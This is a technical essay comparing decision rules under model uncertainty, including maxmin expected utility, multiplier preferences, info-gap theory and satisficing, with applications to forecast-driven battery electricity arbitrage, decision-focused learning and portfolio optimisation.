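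Under minimax regret, adding an option that the agent rejects can also change its choice between the others. Suppose the agent is offered a contract that pays 12 if the risky act's true value is negative and nothing otherwise. If the true value is −2, the contract would have been the best choice, so the risky act's regret rises from 7 to 14. The safe act's largest regret is still 10, and the contract's is 15. The agent therefore switches from the risky act to the safe one, even though the offer gives it no new information about the risky act's value.

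### Ellsberg's urn and sets of probabilities

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that seem reasonable but that no single set of probabilities can explain. In the version that Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use, an urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays 10 if it has the right colour:

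| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1/3 | 3.33 |
| Red | Between 0 and 2/3 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 | 3.33 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 | 6.67 |

In Ellsberg's thought experiment, a ball is drawn from an urn in which the proportion of black balls is known, but the split of the rest between red and yellow is not. Many people would rather bet on "black" than on "red", and on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". In each pair they choose the bet with known odds, a tendency called ambiguity aversion. These choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a payment that two bets have in common should not affect which of them is better. The bets in the second pair are the same as those in the first, except that both now also pay on yellow, so someone who prefers "black" to "red" because it is likelier should also prefer "black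 or yellow" to "red or yellow".

*Maxmin expected utility* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) proposed a theory that permits these choices. The agent has a set of probability distributions instead of one. It calculates each act's expected utility under every distribution and chooses the act whose lowest expected utility is highest. If the set includes a distribution for every possible mix of red and yellow balls, the lowest values are those in the table, and the agent makes Ellsberg's choices.

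Suppose the risky act's true value is either 15 or −2. An estimate of 10 then implies a 12/17 chance of 15, or about 71%. An agent who thinks the chance could be anything from 50% to 90% uses the lowest chance, values the act at 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 2 = 6.5, and takes it. If the range starts at 40%, the value is 4.8 and the agent takes the safe act. The agent makes the same choice as maximin if the range is 0% to 100%, and the same choice as the plug-in optimiser if the range contains only 71%.

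### Multiplier preferences

An agent using maxmin expected utility gives full weight to every distribution in its set and none to those just outside it. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a more gradual rule in 2001, drawing on the theory of robust control. The agent has one reference model q and considers every alternative distribution p, but discounts those far from q. It values an act at

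min over p of E_p[u] + θ KL(p‖q)

where u is the act's utility and KL(p‖q) is the KL divergence of p from q. One can picture an opponent who changes the probabilities to hurt the agent, and who must pay the agent θ for each unit of divergence. If θ is large, the opponent can afford only small changes. A lower θ therefore means that the agent trusts its model less.

The agent does not have to search through all the alternatives, because the minimum equals

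−θ log E_q[exp(−u/θ)]

The distribution that achieves this minimum multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(−u/θ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. This shifts probability towards bad outcomes. For the risky act, with a 71% chance of 15 in the reference model, the results are:

| θ | Value of the risky act | Chance of 15 in the worst-case distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 10.0 | 71% |
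| 100 | 9.7 | 67% |
| 20 | 8.4 | 51% |
| 10 | 6.6 | 30% |
| 5 | 3.7 | 7% |

The agent switches to the safe act when θ falls below about 6.6. As θ approaches zero, the value approaches −2, as in maximin.

The agent can use the worst-case probabilities to judge whether a value of θ is reasonable. Suppose the 71% comes from 17 similar projects, 12 of which succeeded. If the true success rate were 30%, the chance of at least 12 successes would be less than one in a thousand. A θ of 10 is then far too cautious if the agent is worried only about chance variation in its data. It may still be reasonable if the agent suspects that the new project differs from the old ones, but the agent can't work out from the old projects how much to allow for that.

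The agent must also reconsider θ when the stakes change. If both acts' payoffs double and θ remains 10, the risky act is worth 7.5 and the safe act 10. The agent refuses a gamble it would have taken at half the size, although its evidence is the same.

An agent with a single reference model cannot make Ellsberg's choices between bets. The closed form ranks acts exactly as expected utility would for a more risk-averse agent, so among bets with the same prize, the agent always prefers the one more likely to win under q. A theory needs more than one model to explain both Ellsberg's choices and distrust of the model.

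### When every model may be wrong

Formenti uses Hansen and Massimo Marinacci's distinction between three kinds of uncertainty. Under risk, the agent knows the probabilities. Under ambiguity, it has several models and does not know which is right. Under misspecification, all of its models may be wrong.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, developed a criterion that treats ambiguity and misspecification separately. The agent starts with a set Q of "structured" models, which it has some substantive reason to consider, as a government might consider several scientific models of the climate. It also guards against "unstructured" models, which have no such justification and serve only to represent the ways in which the structured ones might be wrong. In its most convenient form, the value of an act is

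min over p of { E_p[u] + θ × (the smallest KL(p‖q) for any q in Q) }

This is the same as calculating the multiplier value under each structured model and taking the lowest. The size of Q reflects doubt about which model is right, and θ reflects doubt about whether any of them is right.

Suppose one adviser's model gives the risky act a 71% chance of being worth 15, and another's gives it 50%. The agent's valuation depends on which doubts it has:

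| Models considered | Trusts that one of them is right (θ infinite) | Fears that none is right (θ = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 71% only | 10.0, expected utility | 6.6, multiplier preferences |
| 71% and 50% | 6.5, maxmin expected utility | 3.3, full criterion |

An agent with only one of the two doubts takes the risky act, but an agent with both takes the safe one. The table shows why Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues regard maxmin expected utility as neutral towards misspecification. An agent using this rule fully trusts that one of its models is right, although the rule is sometimes presented as a general remedy for uncertainty about models.

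Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the criterion from two rankings. The first is a considered judgement, which may leave some acts unranked because the models disagree. The second determines what the agent does, so it has to be complete. An axiom called caution connects them by requiring the agent to take a sure payment unless the considered judgement ranks the uncertain act above it. Without this axiom, the agent could average the results from different models instead of taking the lowest. In the example with θ = 10, equal weights give (6.6 + 3.3)/2, or about 4.9, so the agent would still narrowly prefer the safe act. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret the weight on a model as the probability that it is the closest to the truth. It cannot be the probability that the model is correct, since the agent thinks all the models may be wrong.

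In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, the set of distributions is inferred from an agent's choices and need not be based on evidence. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues instead take Q as given, which makes the criterion easier to use as advice, but someone else must decide which models belong in Q. That decision matters because KL divergence is infinite when an alternative gives some probability to an outcome that the original model rules out. So if neither adviser's model allows the risky act to lose 50, the agent will not guard against that loss, however small θ is.

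### Satisficing

Herbert Simon thought people often lack the information or computing power to find the best option. In 1956 he introduced the word "satisficing" for a simpler procedure: setting an acceptable level and taking the first option that meets it. If no option meets it after a while, the person can lower the level. Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer found that 97% of 628 used-car dealers set prices using a version of this procedure. Most started in the middle of the price range for comparable cars and cut the price by about 3% if a car had not sold after 24 days.

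Satisficing can reduce the optimizer's curse but does not remove it, because an option is more likely to seem acceptable when its value has been overestimated. Suppose many options have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. If the agent takes the first option whose estimate is at least the true value, its expected disappointment is 0.8 standard deviations, however many options there are. For a plug-in optimiser, which picks the option with the highest estimate, the figure is 1.54 when there are ten options. But if the satisficer raises its acceptable level by one standard deviation, its expected disappointment rises to 1.53 standard deviations, almost the same as the optimiser's.

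The basic procedure also does not account for how reliable the estimates are. An agent that needs at least 4 would accept the safe act or the risky one, whichever it considered first.

### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory combines an acceptable level with a measure of reliability. The agent asks how wrong its estimate of each act could be before the act failed to meet the requirement, and takes the act that can tolerate the largest error. In the simplest case, which Ben-Haim applies to the optimizer's curse, an act's robustness is

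(estimate − requirement) / error scale

or zero if the estimate is below the requirement. The error scale reflects how uncertain each estimate is relative to the others, but the agent does not have to set a limit on the size of the errors.

The right choice can depend on how much the agent needs. A firm that needs 4 to pay its debts should take the safe act, which cannot yield less than that. If the firm needs 8, the safe act is certain to fail, so the firm should take the risky one. Maximin selects the safe act in both cases.

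Sniedovich has long argued that info-gap theory is maximin under another name. In the maximin version, the agent chooses an act and an error size, and an opponent then chooses any true value within that distance of the estimate. The agent's score is the error size if the act still meets the requirement, and zero otherwise. The agent's maximin choice is the act with the greatest info-gap robustness.

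*A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* adds the more practical criticism that the method is inherently local. Suppose a firm estimates demand at 100 units but thinks it could be anything from 0 to 1,000. Plan A fails only if demand is between 110 and 120, while plan B succeeds only if demand is between 80 and 120. Plan A can tolerate an error of 10 and plan B an error of 20, so info-gap theory favours plan B. Yet plan B fails across 96% of the possible range, and plan A across only 1%.

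Replying to such criticisms, Ben-Haim (2010) accepts that one can always describe an info-gap choice as a maximin choice by assuming the agent believed in a suitable limit on the errors. But real agents cannot adjust their beliefs to suit the rule. If an agent already thinks that the risky act could be worth −2, maximin and info-gap can lead it to different choices, as they do for the firm that needs 8. This is a good answer to the claim that the rules are interchangeable in practice, but it does not refute Sniedovich's mathematical result.

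Ben-Haim also argues that the method is not local, because the agent considers errors of every size and does not assume that its estimate is right. This does not solve the problem with the two plans, because the calculation stops at the smallest error that causes a failure, and what happens at larger errors does not affect the ranking. The criticism does not apply when an act only gets worse as the error grows in one direction, as with the safe and risky acts.

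Ben-Haim's other defence is that greater robustness sometimes means a greater chance of success. This holds, for instance, if the true value of each act is normally distributed around its estimate with a standard deviation proportional to its error scale. The agent needs to know the ratio of the standard deviations but not their size. It also needs to know that the true values are centred on the estimates, which is false for noisy estimates of options with a common prior.

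This could mislead titotal's charity evaluator, whose programmes have true effects averaging zero with a standard deviation of 100. Suppose the evaluator requires an effect of at least 100 and is comparing a speculative programme, with an estimate of 400 and an error spread of 200, to a grounded one, with an estimate of 150 and an error spread of 50. The speculative programme's robustness is (400 − 100)/200 = 1.5 and the grounded one's is (150 − 100)/50 = 1, so the evaluator picks the speculative one. But after shrinkage, the speculative programme has about a 41% chance of meeting the requirement and the grounded one about 67%. For robustness to be a reliable guide to success, the evaluator would first have to shrink the estimates, using the prior that info-gap theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

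### New information and changes of plan

Rules that use a set of probabilities can also lead an agent to abandon its plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein illustrate this with Ellsberg's urn. An agent wins 10 if the ball drawn is yellow. If it is not yellow, the agent learns this and can then bet on black or red. Before the draw, the agent plans to bet on red, because "red or yellow" has a known 2/3 chance of winning.

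Suppose the agent then learns that the ball is not yellow, and updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule. The chance of black is now between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of red is between 0 and 2/3. The agent switches to black and ends up with "black or yellow", the bet it had rejected. If it paid a small fee to be able to choose later, it is worse off, whatever the colour of the ball, than if it had taken "black or yellow" for free.

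An agent that foresees this change of mind can prevent it by refusing to find out whether the ball is yellow. It would pay up to 3.33 to stay ignorant, which is the difference between the lowest expected payoffs of "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider this irrational. A smoker may sensibly throw away cigarettes because reasoning cannot remove a physical craving, but an agent is free to change how it models uncertainty.

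Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed that the agent keep to its plan by discarding the distributions that would lead it to change the plan. Here the agent would have to rule out every urn with fewer than 20 red balls. The lowest chance of red is then 20/60, the same as for black, so the agent has no reason to switch. But it has no evidence against the urns it ruled out, and an agent that had planned to bet on black would keep them after hearing the same news. In a related example, this way of updating makes an agent's bets depend on how much money it has already spent and cannot recover.

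Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these oddities result from having to choose among three attractive properties. A theory can allow every attitude to ambiguity, let the agent ignore options and events that are no longer possible, or guarantee that the agent will carry out its plans, but it cannot do all three. On his account, an agent that refuses information still values knowing more, but it values committing itself to the plan more highly. He agrees that an agent should not end up with a bet that pays less whatever happens, so it must take its future changes of mind into account. He thinks the remaining objections reflect the critics' own preferences.

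The problem arises only when an agent learns something between making a plan and completing it, so it does not affect a single irrevocable choice between the safe act and the risky one. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent commits to a full plan at the start, which a company that revises its investments every quarter usually cannot do.

### The Bayesian objection

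Bayesians have a more general objection to these rules, based on a theorem of Wald's. It appears in a passage that a reader sent to Gelman (2009) with a question about info-gap theory. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible case and better in some. Wald's theorem says that every admissible rule is the best rule for some prior, and many Bayesians therefore see no point in working with any other kind of rule.

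In the example, a Bayesian would choose the safe act under any prior that gives the risky act less than a 7/17 chance, about 41%, of being worth 15. An agent that chooses the safe act by maximin behaves as if it had such a prior, and the Bayesian can fairly ask whether it believes the chance is that low. But the theorem does not help the agent choose a prior, nor does it imply that an agent who follows one of these rules will act on the same prior in every decision. Ellsberg's choices, for example, require black to be more likely than red in one decision and less likely in the other.

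Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain those choices as a useful habit that people misapply in the laboratory. Outside the laboratory, a person who offers a bet on red may know what is in the urn or may have filled it, so refusing bets with unknown odds protects people from the adverse selection that causes the winner's curse. Refusing is a mistake only when nobody could have manipulated the odds. If this explanation is right, agents should model the other party's motives directly and do not need a general aversion to ambiguity.

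In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) ask Bayesians where the prior should come from. They imagine a health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard set for newborns. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and cause others, and nobody knows how many of each. The official could choose a probability arbitrarily and maximise expected utility, but could hardly defend the decision to bereaved parents on that basis. Savage's axioms require only that beliefs be consistent with one another, so someone who is certain that smoking is harmless and will never change their mind can satisfy them all.

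Gilboa and colleagues admit that maxmin expected utility violates the sure-thing principle, which they find compelling. They claim that an agent without evidence has to give up either some consistency or the requirement that its beliefs be justified, and that giving up some consistency may be more reasonable. The official could follow established medical practice unless there were good reason to depart from it, or plan for the worst case.

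This is a strong argument against treating an arbitrary prior as knowledge, but a set of priors can be arbitrary too. The agent whose lower limit on the chance of success was 50% took the risky act and the one whose limit was 40% did not, though neither had evidence for its limit. To make this choice, however, an agent needs to know only whether the chance is above 41%, not the exact limit. If every probability it finds plausible is above 41%, it should take the risky act whether it is a Bayesian or uses maxmin expected utility. The two approaches can disagree only when the plausible probabilities lie on both sides of 41%.

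## Trading on price forecasts

The operator of a large grid battery makes money by buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. In Germany, the main auction closes at noon on the day before delivery, so the operator has to use a price forecast to choose which hours to buy and sell in. Software usually feeds the forecast into an optimiser, which finds the schedule with the highest forecast profit. What the battery earns from that schedule depends on the actual prices.

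A battery operator has far more evidence than a firm entering a new market. It makes the same kind of decision every day, so it soon has a long record of forecast errors. It can also measure its regret, which most agents cannot do, because a small battery hardly affects prices and the exchange publishes the price for every hour. The operator can therefore calculate afterwards what any other schedule would have earned.

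An energy storage operator cannot check a decision when making it. *Online Energy Storage Arbitrage under Imperfect Predictions* (2025) points out that the value of a storage decision becomes clear only at the end of the trading period. Energy bought at midday is profitable only if the evening price is high enough. The operator largely avoids the adverse selection that hurt Zillow Offers, because everyone in the auction trades at the same price, but forecast noise alone can cause large losses.

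### Price differences that do not exist

Suppose the price is 50 euros per megawatt-hour (MWh) in all 24 hours of a day, and the errors in the hourly forecasts are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 euros. The lowest of the 24 forecasts is then about 30.5 on average and the highest about 69.5. If wear and fees cost 4 euros for each MWh the battery buys and resells, the forecasts imply an average profit of 35 euros per MWh, but the trade loses 4. The optimizer's curse affects both ends of the trade, because the optimiser buys in the hour with the most underestimated price and sells in the hour with the most overestimated one.

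Noise also makes the battery trade too often. Suppose the price difference, or spread, between two particular hours averages zero from day to day, with a standard deviation of 4 euros. The forecast of the spread has an independent error with the same standard deviation, and trading again costs 4 euros. These are the results for 100 such opportunities to trade 1 MWh:

| Rule | Trades | Expected profit by the forecast | Actual average profit |
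|---|---|---|---|
| Trade if the actual spread is above 4 (perfect foresight) | 16 | €33 | €33 |
| Trade if the forecast spread is above 4 | 24 | €80 | −€8 |
| Trade if the forecast spread is above 8 | 8 | €52 | €10 |

The extra 4 euros in the last rule is a guard band, a margin by which the forecast spread must exceed the cost of trading. Matsumoto and Sasanuma proposed guard bands for batteries in a 2026 paper that describes the excess trading as an optimizer's curse. Matsumoto Lab's *Battery Storage Operation Simulator (Beta)* applies the method to price forecasts for the Japanese power exchange. The simulator uses the distribution of past forecast errors to lower the battery's forecast selling price and raise its forecast buying price, then optimises as usual.

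The right margin follows from the shrinkage formula. If the spread between two hours averages m, trading costs c, and the forecast deserves a weight of α, the operator should trade when m + α(forecast − m) is above c. This is the same as requiring a guard band of

(c − m) × (1/α − 1)

In the example, m is 0, c is 4 and α is 0.5, so the guard band is 4. But if the evening price is usually 10 euros above the midday price, the formula gives −6, and the operator should trade even when the forecast spread is slightly negative. The operator therefore cannot set the guard band from the size of past forecast errors alone. A single guard band for all pairs of hours would prevent some bad trades between hours with similar prices, but also some good ones between midday and evening.

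*When and How Should a Power Trader Engage in Arbitrage?* (Heiser, Kazempour and Pourahmadi, 2026) applies a similar idea to a wind farm. The farm can sell its forecast output in the day-ahead auction, or sell more or less than that and settle the difference at a later balancing price. With perfect foresight, it would sell either its full capacity or nothing, depending on which price was higher. The paper's software departs from the output forecast only when a model predicts with enough confidence which price will be higher. In western Denmark, this raised average profit by about 7% for a wind farm with a hydrogen plant attached, compared with always selling the forecast output.

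In the Danish data, the day-ahead price was usually higher than the balancing price, with a median difference of €16.7, but it was €3.3 lower on average because the balancing price occasionally rose very steeply. A trader who always bet on the more likely direction would have won most of the time but lost money overall. Heiser and colleagues therefore set the confidence thresholds according to the profit they produced on earlier data, not the share of correct predictions.

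A battery that holds back energy out of caution when prices seem high may appear to be withholding supply to push prices up. *Battery Bidding under Price Uncertainty in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Yinjun-Wang and Udell, 2026) argues that holding back may instead be a rational response to uncertain prices.

### Errors in level and errors in shape

A battery earns money from differences between prices, so a forecast that is wrong by the same amount in every hour does little harm. Mukherjee and Panda (2026), in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, made this precise for a battery that ends the day with as much charge as it had at the start. If η is the share of purchased energy that the battery can resell, and T is the amount it buys, adding k to every price changes the profit of a schedule by

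−k × (1 − η) × T

With no energy losses, η is 1 and the change is zero. At a typical efficiency of 85%, a forecast that is 10 euros too high in every hour affects the schedule like an extra cost of 1.5 euros per MWh bought, which acts as a small guard band. Errors in the forecast shape of the day's prices cost much more, because they can lead the battery to buy and sell in the wrong hours.

An operator can turn a harmless error in the level into a harmful error in the shape by "correcting" the forecast. Many markets have a price cap, and it seems sensible to reduce any forecast above the cap to the cap itself, since the actual price cannot be higher. This is called clipping, and it can only bring each forecast closer to the actual price. Mukherjee and Panda show how it can still lose money, using a battery with no energy losses that can buy 1 MWh in one period and sell it in the next. Trading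 costs 4 and the price cap is 10:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Spread | Mean squared error | Decision | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual prices | 5 | 10 | 5 | | | |
| Original forecast | 7 | 14 | 7 | (2² + 4²)/2 = 10 | Trade | 10 − 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Clipped forecast | 7 | 10 | 3 | (2² + 0²)/2 = 2 | Do not trade | 0 |

Clipping reduces the mean squared error from 10 to 2 and the profit from 1 to 0. The original forecast was too high in both periods but correctly showed that the spread was worth more than the cost of trading. Clipping corrected only the second price, which made the spread look too small.

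Occasional clipping is usually safe. On the Indian power exchange, which sets a price for every 15 minutes, Mukherjee and Panda found that clipping one set of forecasts cost almost nothing on days when it affected up to a quarter of the 96 prices. When it affected between a quarter and half of them, it cost about 4% of the profit available with perfect foresight. A battery that takes four hours to empty sells in about 20 of the 96 periods. If clipping affects only some of these, the optimiser can still identify them as the best times to sell, but if it affects many more than 20 periods, all the clipped periods look equally good. Operators don't have to clip their forecasts, because the cap applies only to actual prices.

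### How much forecasts are worth

A good forecast adds less than one might expect, because the daily pattern of prices is fairly regular. Le Roux-Tardif (2026), in *Price Information Is Not Enough*, simulated a two-hour battery on 939 days of French day-ahead prices. The simplest bidder used only the average price for each hour in each month. Others used the actual prices with artificial noise added, or with part of the information removed:

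| What the bidder uses | Yearly revenue per megawatt |
|---|---|
| Actual prices (perfect foresight) | €61,100 |
| Only the correct order of the day's prices | €59,700 |
| Average prices by month and hour | €47,500 |
| Actual prices plus noise of €40 per MWh, shrunk towards the averages | about €41,000 |
| Actual prices plus noise of €40 per MWh, at face value | about €31,000 |
| Actual prices with the day's highest and lowest swapped | €28,600 |

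Bidding on the averages alone earns 78% of what perfect foresight would. This slightly overstates how well the averages do, because each day's averages include prices from later days, which a real bidder would not have. A forecast could add at most €13,600 a year, and following a noisy one can lose more than that. Bidders earned less than they would have using the averages once the standard deviation of the noise passed a level somewhere between €10 and €20 per MWh. The averages have a typical error of €39, so a forecast can be much more accurate than the averages and still earn less.

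Surprisingly, shrinkage did not prevent this. With the right prior, an agent that shrinks a noisy forecast towards the averages should do at least as well as one that ignores the forecast. Le Roux-Tardif's shrinkage rule treated each hour separately and set the weight on the forecast by comparing the noise with the variation of prices around their averages. But much of that variation probably comes from prices being high or low for a whole day, which makes little difference to a battery.

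If 80% of the variance was of this kind, the shape of the day would vary with a standard deviation of only about €17.5. With noise of €40, the right weight on the forecast's shape would then be about 0.16, but the rule used about 0.49. An agent can therefore apply the correct formula to the wrong quantity. The rule used the forecast's reliability for prices, but the battery operator needs its reliability for price differences.

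For the same reason, real forecasts may do less harm than artificial noise of the same size. Independent noise changes the shape of the day's prices as much as it can, while real errors often affect neighbouring hours together. When Le Roux-Tardif made the errors in successive hours similar, the shrinkage rule's loss compared with the averages fell by more than half.

van Sandbergen (2025), in *Optimized Operation of Standalone Battery Energy Storage Systems*, tested commercial forecasts on a simulated German battery for a month in 2024. The day-ahead forecast had a root mean squared error of €15.5 per MWh, which is inside the range where Le Roux-Tardif's bidders began to lose money. Yet using it instead of perfect foresight reduced day-ahead revenue by only 7%, from €41,400 to €38,400. That is much better than the 22% that the French bidder gave up by using averages, although the two simulations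 covered different countries, periods and batteries.

The battery could also change its position in two later markets. When the real forecast replaced perfect foresight in the first market only, total revenue rose from €131,500 to €132,100, because the battery more than made up its loss in the other two. When van Sandbergen used a real forecast for the second market too, revenue in that market fell by a third and the total fell to €126,500. The fall in the total understates the cost of forecast errors, because the battery still had perfect foresight in the last market, which provided more than half of its revenue. With large simulated errors in the last market as well, the total fell to €77,100.

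In continuous trading, a battery operator can see the prices currently on offer, so it can trade without a forecast. It can lock in any profitable pair of trades and revise them whenever prices change. *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (Hirsch, Schaurecker and Wozabal, 2026) compared this strategy with one that also used forecasts to decide when to wait for a better price. In simulations based on German order books from 2023 and 2024, using forecasts raised profits by up to 42% for batteries that take four hours to empty and up to 27% for two-hour batteries, but lowered them for one-hour batteries.

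The forecasts predicted lows that were too low and highs that were too high. An operator who trusts these forecasts will sometimes wait for prices that never come and then have to rearrange their trades shortly before delivery. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that longer-lasting batteries are less exposed to any single bad forecast. They also added a rule to stop following the forecasts once losses reach a certain level. The rule prevented the worst losses but sometimes stopped good trades too early.

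### Judging a forecast

Forecasters usually measure accuracy by the average size of their errors. But a battery operator mainly needs to know the order of prices, so *When Forecast Accuracy Fails* (Falezza, 2026) proposes judging forecasts by Kendall's rank correlation instead. Across all pairs of periods in a day, this is the share that the forecast puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A score of 0.9 means that 95% of pairs are in the right order. In simulations of German intraday trading, forecasts with a score above about 0.85 to 0.95 earned at least 97% of the profit available with perfect foresight.

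That threshold comes from artificial forecasts, and it rose to between 0.95 and 0.99 when Falezza constructed them differently. The study's realistic forecasts provide little evidence that rank correlation is the better measure, because ranking them by average error gives the same order as ranking them by profit. They do show that greater accuracy can add little profit. The best forecast had half the average error of another but earned only 0.5 percentage points more of the available profit, because both already put nearly all the prices in the right order.

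When profit is the measure of a forecast, a poor trading rule can make a bad forecast look good. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices* (Hirsch and Ziel, 2026) examines a popular rule for forecasts that give a range of possible prices. The trader offers to buy in the cheapest hour at a price near the top of that hour's forecast range, and to sell in the most expensive hour at a price near the bottom of its range. The trade goes ahead only if the market accepts both offers.

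Suppose the two prices are independent and normally distributed, with averages of 40 and 60 and standard deviations of 10. If the trader sets each limit to have an 80% chance of acceptance according to the forecast, it earns 17.3 on average with a perfect forecast. With a forecast that overstates both standard deviations as 20, it earns 20.0, because the market accepts both offers 91% of the time instead of 64%. The overstatement helps only because the original limits were too strict for a trade that is usually profitable. A company that chose its forecaster by trading profit would reward exaggeration, and the forecast would mislead anyone who used it for another purpose.

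Hirsch and Ziel also warn that even well-designed trading rules may not distinguish good forecasts from mediocre ones. Two forecasts that lead to the same schedule earn the same profit, even if one is much more accurate, and they may earn very different profits with another battery.

### Training forecasts for the decision

The standard approach, predict-then-optimise, trains a model to predict prices as accurately as possible and then gives its forecasts to an optimiser. Decision-focused learning instead trains the model to make forecasts that lead to good decisions. A simple model cannot predict every hour well, and ordinary training gives an error at three in the morning the same weight as an equal error at the evening peak. Decision-focused training can give more weight to the errors that would change the optimiser's schedule.

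Regret is the natural measure to minimise, but it gives the training algorithm too little guidance. Suppose trading costs 4 and the actual spread is 5. Any forecast spread above 4 leads to the right decision and a regret of 0, while any forecast below 4 gives a regret of 1. Training usually makes many small adjustments that each reduce the error a little. Moving the forecast from 2 to 3 is an improvement, but regret stays at 1, so the algorithm gets no signal that the change helped.

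Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas proposed a substitute called the SPO+ loss. In the form that Mukherjee and Panda use for batteries, it is

SPO+ loss = Π(2f − p) − 2J(f, z) + Π(p)

Here p is the actual prices and f is the forecast prices. Π is the highest profit possible at a given set of prices, z is the schedule that would have been best at the actual prices, and J(f, z) is the profit z would make at the forecast prices. If the actual spread is 5, the loss is zero for any forecast spread of at least 4.5 and rises by 2 for every unit below that. If the actual spread is 3, the battery should not trade, and the loss is zero for any forecast spread up to 3.5 and rises by 2 for every unit above that. The loss is never smaller than the regret, and it falls steadily as the forecast moves towards values that lead to the right decision.

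In the two-period example, the original forecast of (7, 14) has an SPO+ loss of zero, although both prices are wrong. A forecast of (107, 114) would also have a loss of zero. For a battery with no energy losses, the SPO+ loss depends only on the differences between the forecast prices, and even at 85% efficiency it barely depends on their level. The level can therefore drift during training, which does no harm until the operator clips the forecast. Clipping can remove a spread that the model had learned correctly.

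Mukherjee and Panda observed this drift in the Indian market. With a short training run, the forecasts in the first year were about 2,450 rupees per MWh too high on average, in a market with a price cap of 12,000, later lowered to 10,000. With 33 times as many training steps, the error fell to about 430. They also found a simpler remedy, which is to take the level of the forecasts from an ordinary regression and use decision-focused training only for their shape.

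They then compared five decision-focused variants with ordinary forecasts over 1,158 days, from July 2023 to August 2026. Perfect foresight would have earned about 6.67 million rupees per megawatt-year. The regret of each method, on the same scale, was:

| Forecast | Regret (rupees per megawatt-year) |
|---|---|
| Equal-weight average of the three statistical forecasts below | 243,000 |
| LASSO, a regression that drops unhelpful inputs | 271,000 |
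| Best decision-focused variant, a neural network | 290,000 |
| Gradient boosting | 294,000 |
| Ordinary regression | 317,000 |
| Worst decision-focused variant | 350,000 |

The average beat every decision-focused variant, and the differences were too consistent to be chance. It still led when Mukherjee and Panda trained the variants for longer, chose the settings of the two best variants with hindsight, and compared it with the neural network on seven other battery designs. Averaging probably helps because independent errors partly cancel, which removes some of the false price spreads that lead to bad trades. The advantage over the best variant was only about 0.7% of the profit available with perfect foresight, so most of the battery's value did not depend on the method.

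The test somewhat favoured the average, because Mukherjee and Panda had already found that it did well in earlier work on the same data. On 53 later days, when nearly two thirds of prices were at the cap, the ordinary regression did best. The average still had less regret than all five variants, but the difference was clear for only one.

Other evidence is more favourable to decision-focused learning. The neural network had about 9% less regret than the regression that supplied its level. Mukherjee and Panda also cite a 2026 study by Alkhulaifi and colleagues that reports strong results for energy storage in a different setting. Heiser and colleagues' wind-farm software, which set its bids and confidence thresholds by their effect on profit, also outperformed its benchmark.

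In 2022 Yichun Hu, Nathan Kallus and Xiaojie Mao showed theoretically that predict-then-optimise can learn good decisions faster than decision-focused learning when its model is correctly specified. In 2023 Elmachtoub, Henry Lam and others reached a similar conclusion, and found that the advantage can reverse when the model is misspecified. An operator with a poor model and plenty of data therefore has the most to gain from decision-focused learning. If it can build several good forecasts, it should compare any decision-focused method with their average, not just with the weakest of them.

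### Portfolios

In the portfolio selection method that Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, an investor estimates each asset's expected return, its variance and its covariance with the others, and an optimiser finds the portfolio with the best balance between return and risk. In 1989 Richard Michaud called such optimisers "estimation-error maximizers" because they put the most money into assets with high estimated returns and low estimated risks, which are the assets whose estimates are most likely to be too favourable.

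The effect is strongest when assets are similar. Suppose two shares each have an expected return of 5% a year above the return on cash, a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.95, and that an investor's best choice, given their attitude to risk, is to put half their money in each. If the investor estimates the returns at 6% and 4%, the optimiser allocates 440% of their money to the first share, financed by short-selling (borrowing and selling) the second to the value of 340%. The investor expects this portfolio to return 12.8% above cash, but it averages only 5%, the same as the even split, and its standard deviation is 32% rather than about 20%.

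An error of this size is ordinary. The difference between the two returns has a standard deviation of 6.3% a year, so even after ten years of data, an estimate of the average difference will typically be wrong by 2 percentage points. The optimiser reacts so strongly because the two shares move together, which makes buying one and selling the other look like a nearly safe way to profit from the difference. As with the battery, an error shared by both estimates does less harm. If both were too high by the same amount, an investor who had to invest exactly 100% of their money would still divide it equally.

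In a 1993 study of ten large American shares, Vijay Chopra and William Ziemba found that, for an investor with moderate risk tolerance, errors in expected returns were about eleven times as harmful as errors of the same relative size in variances, and more than twenty times as harmful as those in covariances. The gap was smaller for cautious investors, who give less weight to expected returns. Expected returns are also the hardest of these inputs to estimate, so errors in them tend to be the largest.

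In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 methods of optimising a portfolio, including several designed to reduce estimation error, with dividing money equally among all the assets. No method was consistently better than equal weights across the seven data sets they used. They calculated that with returns like those of American shares, the basic optimisation method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

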